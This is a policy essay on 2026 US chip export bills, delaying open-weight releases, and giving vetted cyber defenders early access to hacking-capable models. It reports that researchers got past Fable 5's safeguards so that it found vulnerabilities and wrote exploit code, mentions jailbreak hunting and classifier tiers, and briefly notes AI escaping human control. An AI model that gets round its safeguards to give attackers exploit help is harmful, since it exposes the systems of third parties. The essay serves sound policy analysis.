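The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents the bill as a way for American companies to keep competing wherever that is safe. On present numbers, it would work as a ban. One of the bill's stated aims, to crowd Chinese chipmakers out of their home market with American chips, also conflicts with its 25% test. If that aim succeeded, Huawei would make fewer chips, none of its chip models would reach 25%, and the department would have to stop the American sales.

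### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is closer to passing a simpler measure. Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30 with Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts) and four other senators from both parties. It would require the Commerce Department to deny all licenses to send the strongest data-center chips to companies from China and other countries under arms embargoes. Its main limit is the January rule's TPP of 21,000, which Blackwells exceed and the H200 does not.

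Chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 face a much lower limit, a TPP of 4,800. Rubin chips would easily exceed it, but so would a new chip with a third of the H200's processing power. Nvidia could keep applying to sell the H200, but even a weaker replacement designed for China would have to stay under the lower limits.

For chips that remain eligible, including the H200, the department would have to send each proposed license to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. It would certify, with its analysis, that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services, that American customers will not face shortages and that the sale will not harm America's lead in total compute. The bill as introduced contains no special procedure for blocking a license, so Congress could stop a sale only by passing an ordinary law or applying political pressure.

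That text would also cancel existing licenses and suspend new ones until two weeks after the administration gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. In that strategy, the administration would have to determine whether China would cut back on making its own chips if its companies could buy American ones, the main point in dispute between Lutnick and his critics. The bill would let approved American companies ship chips without a license to data centers they control in countries not under arms embargoes, and officials would consider extending the exemption to companies from allied countries.

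The Senate bill as introduced set no end date for the ban on the strongest chips. The version that a House committee approved in January would have kept the ban for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). In July Banks got the Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, with an 18-month ban, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The length of this ban is unrelated to the 18-month lag that officials cited in defense of the H200.

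If the ban began in December 2026, it would end around June 2028. By then Blackwells would be about three years old and, at one new generation a year, two or three generations behind. The Act would therefore delay the decision on selling them at least until they were about as dated as the H200 is now. It has no schedule for raising the limit, and after the ban the department could refuse or approve sales as it does today.

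The bill's chances improved during 2026. In August, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action had asked House leaders to keep it in the defense bill, along with two others that aim to stop China from getting around limits on chip sales. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips abroad, by location or by inventory checks. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

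Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the package needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it in the defense bill. The leaders expected to publish the text within days. Congress had not voted on the bill by December 4, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

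### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. The requirement covers a data center that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia, but not a data center that someone else owns and rents to Chinese customers. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cites reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

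The Commerce Department released a rule on this practice on November 16. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and his ties to one of its former executives.

Moolenaar's letter had also called remote access a loophole, but he did not want to close it entirely. He would have let American cloud companies rent Chinese customers any chip good enough to sell them, because a cloud company can check who its customers are, log every job and refuse military users or large training runs. He thought renting would keep Chinese developers on American technology just as a sale would. The SCALE Act applies its export limit to remote use too, but its 5% cap would make approvals unlikely. The defense bill will also include language on remote access that Senator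 Dave McCormick backed.

Present policy favors sales over rentals for chips like the H200. The January rule eased sales into China but not to Chinese companies' data centers abroad, and the November rule is meant to close the rental loophole. If the US government intends to let China use the H200 at all, renting it out through American companies would leave the United States with more control than selling it, because a cloud company can cut off a customer but a seller cannot take back a chip.

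### The industry's objections

Technology companies have strongly opposed all three bills, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. In November 2026, Tiahrt asked Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave such provisions out again to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

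An 18-month ban would do Nvidia little immediate harm. The department already presumes denial for Blackwells, so the ban would prevent few sales. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, and it can sell its chips elsewhere as long as they are scarce. The objection is stronger for makers of chipmaking equipment. ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the patterns on chips, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act for such companies, which would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

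American companies also have conflicting interests. Moolenaar argued that selling even moderately better chips to China would undercut the American cloud companies and AI laboratories that compete with the buyers. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for the AI OVERWATCH Act, adds that American firms should not have to wait behind Chinese customers for scarce chips. The January rule already requires sellers to certify that American firms will not have to wait, so this argument supports writing the condition into law, where a later administration could not drop it on its own.

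The warning that restrictions will hand the Chinese market to Huawei is harder to answer. Moolenaar's letter proposed letting American companies sell chips slightly better than Huawei's, but the SCALE Act in practice would not allow this. Supporters can reply that Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make. Reported orders for more than 2 million H200s exceed even the highest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, so Huawei could probably have sold everything it made whatever Washington did. That reply holds for a year or two, but over a longer period unmet demand gives Huawei and its suppliers a reason to build more factories. The effect of a ban then depends on whether limits on chipmaking machines hold them back.

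Companies also want rules they can plan around. A law is harder to reverse than a regulation, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would settle the rules for Blackwells until about mid-2028. The SCALE Act would offer less certainty than Moolenaar suggests. A small change in Huawei's estimated output could switch the policy from a 110% limit to refusing all sales, and exporters could not check the classified part of the evidence.

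Smuggling raises doubts about any of these limits. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators at a hearing on December 3 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also defended the company's compliance with the controls. If smuggling is widespread, a legal limit overstates the real lead, and a ban may move some sales to the black market. But smuggling is more a reason to track chips than to sell them, and tracking looks feasible. Days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for American government audits.

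## The case for releasing model weights late

Limits on chips target a rival state, but a delay on model weights affects everyone outside the developer, because a company that publishes weights cannot choose who downloads them. Most people who favor a delay worry more about criminals and terrorists than about foreign governments. They want time to prepare for what attackers will do with a model, and they accept that researchers, small companies and allies will also have to wait.

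### The adaptation buffer

The argument for delay accepts that dangerous AI capabilities can't be contained forever. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep catastrophically misusable AI away from malicious people indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, secure model weights and build safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she thinks the capability will spread anyway, because its cost keeps falling.

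Training the best models gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3. Its training compute cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By a later count, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

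Toner therefore separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Limiting how many players can build the most advanced models is a frontier target. A government can concentrate on the few who can afford the largest clusters of chips, and she thinks export controls on chips suit that purpose. Stopping novices from engineering smallpox is a fixed-capability target, because a model that can help them is just as dangerous when it is three years old and runs on a gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

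She calls the period before a capability has spread the adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Against hacking, she suggests training infrastructure operators, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

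The buffer begins when someone can clearly forecast the capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by holding back weights, and evaluators can lengthen it by seeing the danger sooner, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. If open models acquire a capability two years after the first closed model does, the buffer lasts 30 months when evaluators see the capability coming six months before the closed model has it, but 18 months when they notice it six months afterwards. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said some of its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

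Many people who call for nonproliferation say, when she presses them, that they want open releases delayed by only a year or two, which is close to her own view. She limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful about machines that escape human control, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines like that.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

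Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to prepare. They divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Publishing weights later delays the second step, while adaptation targets only the last three.

The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognize the emails and by restricting access to sensitive files. If the criminal steals files anyway, the company can remedy the harm, for example by having planted misleading documents among them. For terrorist attacks on infrastructure, the paper suggests better intrusion detection to avoid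 attacks, AI-assisted cybersecurity to defend against them, and backup systems and rapid repair plans to remedy the damage.

Remedies can work even if evaluators fail to foresee how attackers will use a new model. A backup power line, for example, helps whether hackers or a storm brought down the first one. The framework also supports eventual release, because adaptation lets a society get more of the benefits of open weights with less of the harm. Without adaptation, a society can only restrict them. But Bernardi and colleagues do not assess how well their suggested measures would work or estimate how long each would take. A government would need to know both to decide how long to delay release.

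### What developers have delayed, and why

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, according to the OpenAI report quoted in the online essay *Staged release*. In May OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four versions, so that others could check the models for bias and train people and software to recognize machine-written text.

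When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detection software caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The nine-month delay therefore produced a detection tool and some evidence about misuse, although that evidence also fits the view that GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need the delay. Since then, developers have offered most frontier models only through APIs, and "staged release" has come to mean almost any cautious start, such as admitting a few users first. According to the essay, this probably doesn't matter much while each release improves only slightly on the last, but it will probably matter more once small improvements could enable catastrophic misuse.

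Elon Musk's company xAI has tended to publish models after newer ones replace them. It published Grok 1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4, according to Open Source For You's *Elon Musk and xAI open source Grok 2.5* (2025). Musk called Grok 2.5 the company's "best model last year", Jiang reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Because Grok 3 came between Grok 2.5 and Grok 4, the public received a model two generations behind xAI's best. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* describes its license as limiting commercial versions built on it.

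Musk promised at the time to publish Grok 3's weights in about six months. They were due in February 2026, when Grok 3 was a year old, but were still unpublished, and Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether they would come, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). The owner can extend this kind of delay for as long as it likes. Missed release dates don't harm defenders, but users can't plan around them, and Musk did not tie the six months to any defense that should be ready by then.

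OpenAI followed another pattern in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before launching GPT-5, a stronger closed model that it could sell. But a model can trail the closed frontier overall and still be close to it on the capability that matters. On the biological-weapons test described earlier, gpt-oss nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model of the time.

Developers can also have commercial reasons to publish older capabilities. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to its board in October 2022. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In it, Altman wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3, then two years old, before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A company with that motive will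 time its release by what competitors are doing, regardless of whether society's defenses are ready.

### The marginal-risk test and how it drifts

A developer can also ignore dates and ask how much danger a release would add to what is already public. OpenAI applied a version of this marginal-risk test to gpt-oss. It postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing and deliberately retrained the model to perform malicious tasks. It then published the weights because it concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, open or closed. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, this approach may seem sensible but rests on "a moving target", and OpenAI applied it without outside oversight.

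The test makes sense for a single release. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one only deprives other users of it. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a novice using the best open model can complete 20% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and developers may publish any model that adds at most three percentage points. If each release adds the full three points, novices can complete half the steps after ten releases, although every release passed the test. If developers instead measured each model against the original 20%, with a total allowance of ten points, the fourth release would fail because it would bring the increase to 12 points.

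Developers who skip the test raise the baseline for those who take it. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models, but the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off. Including closed models therefore sets the baseline above what an attacker can use unsupervised.

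The added risk also depends on who the outsiders are. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports an argument by a senior engineer at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, that publishing the strongest Chinese weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has it, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for a rival state but weaker for terrorists, since someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs only one running copy of the model, and the cost of running it will fall.

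### The weights provision of the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the US government wrote a similar test into a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The outsiders were foreign companies and governments, including many friendly ones. Applications faced a presumption of denial except for 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from those allies could mostly receive weights without a license if they met security requirements.

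A model escaped the control if it met any one of three conditions:

1. Its developer had published the weights.
2. Its training had used fewer than 10^26 computational operations, more than any open model was then known to have used.
3. Its training had used fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks.

The third condition raised the threshold as open models improved. If someone published a model that would take 4 × 10^26 training operations to match, every closed model trained with less than that could be exported freely. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the Department of Energy were to determine which open model was the most powerful.

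The bureau's aims resembled Toner's. It wanted officials to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the most advanced weights spread around the world. Foreign customers could still use the same models through APIs. The bureau's threshold had the same weakness as the marginal-risk test, because every stronger open release, including those by Chinese companies, would have loosened it. General benchmarks are also a poor guide to particular dangers, so a closed model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at virology could have qualified for export.

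The bureau did not delay the release of open weights. It judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, because small research groups and businesses could use them and independent researchers could study their dangers. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, this exemption gave countries outside the favored group a reason to turn to open models, of which China was the most prolific supplier.

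The provision never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule was formally still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. Many accounts nonetheless describe the rule as rescinded. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent the White House a final rule in February 2026, apparently to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

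The US government considered restricting open weights directly in the summer of 2026, after strong Chinese releases. Seventy-seven companies and organizations signed a letter against broad or premature limits, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. By September the government had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). American developers therefore still largely decide for themselves whether to delay publishing their weights.

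### When two years is too short

Suppose the best open model always stayed two years behind the best closed one, a generous assumption given that Mozilla's report put the lag at about four months. Once a closed model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the world would have two years to prepare, whether or not that was enough. Each new dangerous capability would start another two-year period, so if one appeared every six months, governments would always be preparing for four at once.

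For some threats, a short fixed delay is enough. In 2017 researchers broke SHA-1, an old algorithm that software used to check files and digital signatures, and waited 90 days before publishing their code. Replacements already existed, so SHA-1's remaining users only had to switch. Many biological defenses would take longer. A government could probably stockpile masks and tighten the screening of DNA orders within two years, since those steps mainly take money and rules. But scientists have been trying to develop a universal flu vaccine for decades, and once one exists, companies will still have to test and manufacture it and health services will have to deliver it.

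Defenders may not need to finish all their preparations if they always have better AI than attackers. Toner discusses the idea that a later model's biomedical knowledge could produce vaccines against viruses designed with an earlier one. She thinks this would work to some extent in some cases. The approach is more promising for software, where defenders can distribute a fix in days, than for medicine, where a better design does little to speed up factories and clinical trials. It also requires defenders to get the strongest models early, which is the purpose of vetted access.

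Toner concedes much of the objection. She expects trouble if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, and she allows that the buffer may be too short even for a single threat. A new technique could also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She still argues that indefinite secrecy would be worse, because it would become more invasive and less effective as costs fell.

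The objection refutes the claim that a two-year delay makes publication safe, but it does not support immediate release, which would leave even less time to prepare defenses. It is best read as an argument for a longer delay when the defense is harder. No developer can ensure that alone, because the delay ends for everyone once another developer publishes an equally capable model.

### Releasing when the defenses are ready

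Instead of waiting a fixed period, a developer could withhold a model's weights until defenses are ready. It would identify and disclose the attacks the model makes possible, and release the weights only after governments and companies had put protections in place. *Beyond the Binary* takes a similar approach, with safety criteria for each release. Under such a rule, a model that helps hackers might be held back for months, and one that helps people build biological weapons for many years. Developers and users who wanted the weights would also have a reason to press for better defenses.

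If release has to wait until defenses are ready, someone must decide when they are, and many of the people involved will want to say yes. Suppose a government allows four years for a biodefense program, and the program is half finished when they end. By then the model is old, users have been waiting, and the developer has made plans. Officials will be tempted to declare the partial program sufficient or to accept a plan that exists mainly on paper. If they do, the weights will be released on schedule with the defenses unfinished. An independent body could resist this pressure better than the developer could, provided it had published in advance what counts as ready, such as a minimum share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

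The rule also works only if evaluators foresee the important attacks before release. If they miss one, nobody will have prepared for it, and the developer cannot recall the weights. For some threats, the only adequate defense may be something a free society would reject, such as monitoring all internet traffic. The condition would then never be met, and waiting for it would amount to the permanent nonproliferation that Toner considers unworkable. Critics of long delays add that they concentrate power in the companies that keep the models.

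Conditional release also needs other developers to cooperate. *Beyond the Binary* points out that the industry has no common standard, so one company can do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The more cautious company would then have little reason to keep waiting, because under the marginal-risk test its own model would no longer add much risk.

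Chinese developers are the most important test of whether such a standard could work, and some Chinese scholars support one. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers could release basic models after registering them, but that frontier models should undergo a security assessment and export controls. Under the proposal, developers should in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security. Huang Li would bar the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. China's Ministry of Commerce has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on the most advanced models, but the government had not put these ideas into law by August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after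 launching it.

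## The case for letting vetted users in first

Unlike a company that publishes weights, a developer that keeps its model behind an API can choose its first customers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave people who defend computer systems access to models with strong hacking skills before offering comparable access to anyone else. The people left out of these programs are mostly the general public. For a few weeks in June, the US government also tried to shut out foreigners, including people in allied countries.

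### Why defenders should go first

The argument works best for software. A model that can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder misuse a program, is as useful to the program's owner as to an attacker. If the owner finds a flaw first and releases a fix, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who has installed the update. A head start of a few months can therefore do lasting good, even if attackers later get an equally capable model.

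Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the first such program, made this case in April. The company expected hacking skills like its new model's to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to act before then. Google's vice president for security described early access in almost the same words as Toner, calling it an "adaptation window" (Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

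A delay on open weights also creates an adaptation buffer, but defenders have to prepare without using the model. Vetted access lets them use it while they prepare. The developer also doesn't have to choose one release date for everything, because the public can have most of a model's abilities immediately while only approved users get the dangerous ones. The arrangement fails once someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

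The argument is weaker for biology, where defenses take much longer to reach people. Anthropic still runs a separate vetted program for life scientists, mainly to keep its safeguards from blocking legitimate research.

### How a tiered API works

A developer often cannot tell a defensive request from an offensive one by reading it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants an exploit, a working attack, for a published flaw to check that a repair holds. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, but the version for vetted defenders wrote the code. When the user asked for the attack to be run against a live website, the defenders' version also refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, complied. The developer cannot tell from the second request whether the user owns the website, so it has to check the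 user.

Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, individuals submit a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while companies give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work, and Anthropic approves them for one of three tiers, which it introduced in October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
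|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized practice attacks, writing exploits | Organizations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized practice attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations only | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in each review |

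Approval covers only an organization's own systems unless the organization applies separately to serve clients. Anthropic normally keeps vetted users' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to take over a vetted account.

These checks can fail. OpenAI has removed some individuals from its lower tier after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again. Much of the rest of the vetting relies on what applicants declare about their own security and their authority to test a system.

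Developers can separate the tiers by changing a model's settings or by training another model. In August OpenAI reorganized its program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters that screen requests to its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better on some hacking tasks. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the public version of Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol itself still refused them.

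Anthropic relies more on settings. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each exchange with ordinary users. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June, requests that the classifiers flagged as hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

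With this design, the margin between the public and vetted users depends almost entirely on the safeguards. On one of Anthropic's own hacking tests, the publicly sold Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, a recent model that was available only to vetted users, scored 61.7%. An Opus 5.5 customer who fully bypassed the safeguards would therefore have a model that can hack better than Mythos 5.1.

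### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. About 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries, joined the program in June.

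On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with its safeguards against hacking lifted. Before the launch, it had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test.

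### The Commerce Department's order

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The AI Diffusion rule's controls on exporting weights had never taken practical effect.

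According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. This reply applies the marginal-risk test, under which a bypass matters only if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

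Even if the government was right to worry, nationality was a poor measure of the danger. The bypass worked regardless of the user's nationality, yet the order cut off a hospital's security team in an allied country and left an American criminal's access alone. It also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners had, so it took a defensive tool away from them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in the cybersecurity and tech industries.

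The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. The Commerce Department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

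Anthropic has promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It has trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so part of the settlement's burden falls on ordinary programmers.

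### GPT-5.6 and the 30-day framework

While the Anthropic models were still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, using unclear criteria.

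OpenAI complied but objected to the practice. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI's own Daybreak program also limits access, but there OpenAI selects the defenders, whereas under this process the government could decide which of OpenAI's customers came first.

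President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 directing federal agencies to create a more regular process, under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release, according to Fortune (2026). The government then becomes the first vetted user and can test both a model's abilities and its safeguards. OpenAI called its own limited initial release voluntary, but the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, so it is hard to say how free OpenAI was to refuse.

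Google has also released models to vetted users first. In July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized security model, to governments and trusted partners (Tolomia (2026), in *Google is launching three new AI models*). Its Fairwind Program opened in September with more than 650 partners and gives access only to their security staff. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, it gave the model first to some cyber defenders through Fairwind and was taking part in the government's voluntary testing, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. It opened Carbon to developers, businesses and paying consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

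### How long the head start lasted

The table shows the time from the first vetted access to the day the public could use a comparable model, with any safeguards the developer had added.

| Model for vetted users | First vetted access in 2026 | Comparable public model | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | Fable 5, June 9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7 | GPT-5.5, about two weeks earlier | None |
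| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Fable 5, the same day | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | The same model, by August 10 | At most 1.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | The same model, November 10 | 0.4 |

The table includes GPT-5.5-Cyber because OpenAI said it was meant to be more willing than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. The date for GPT-5.6 Sol is the latest it could be, because OpenAI was by then describing the filters it used on the model in production. If the June suspension counts against Fable 5, the wait for Mythos-level ability rises from 2.1 months to 2.8.

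Vetted users' head start has lasted from zero to about three months for general skills such as programming, but much longer for hacking. Eight months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic still reserves Mythos models for vetted users, while the public gets the same underlying model with hacking requests blocked. OpenAI followed a similar path with Astra, a stronger model that it delayed in August because tests had shown critical hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). Astra is now available, but only Daybreak Red users get it with reduced refusals.

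Thirteen days of early access to Carbon is short compared with the time it takes to repair software. Developers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and Anthropic found that open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch a serious one. A defender who found a flaw on Carbon's first day could not have counted on a patch being finished, let alone installed, by the day the public got the model.

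### What defenders did with the time

By May 22, about six weeks after launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's first progress update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. These are the companies' own counts, and they probably also searched harder after receiving a powerful new tool.

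Anthropic reported that in its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. If the 62.4% rate holds for the rest, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 to the maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14% of those reported and about 2% of those the scan had probably found.

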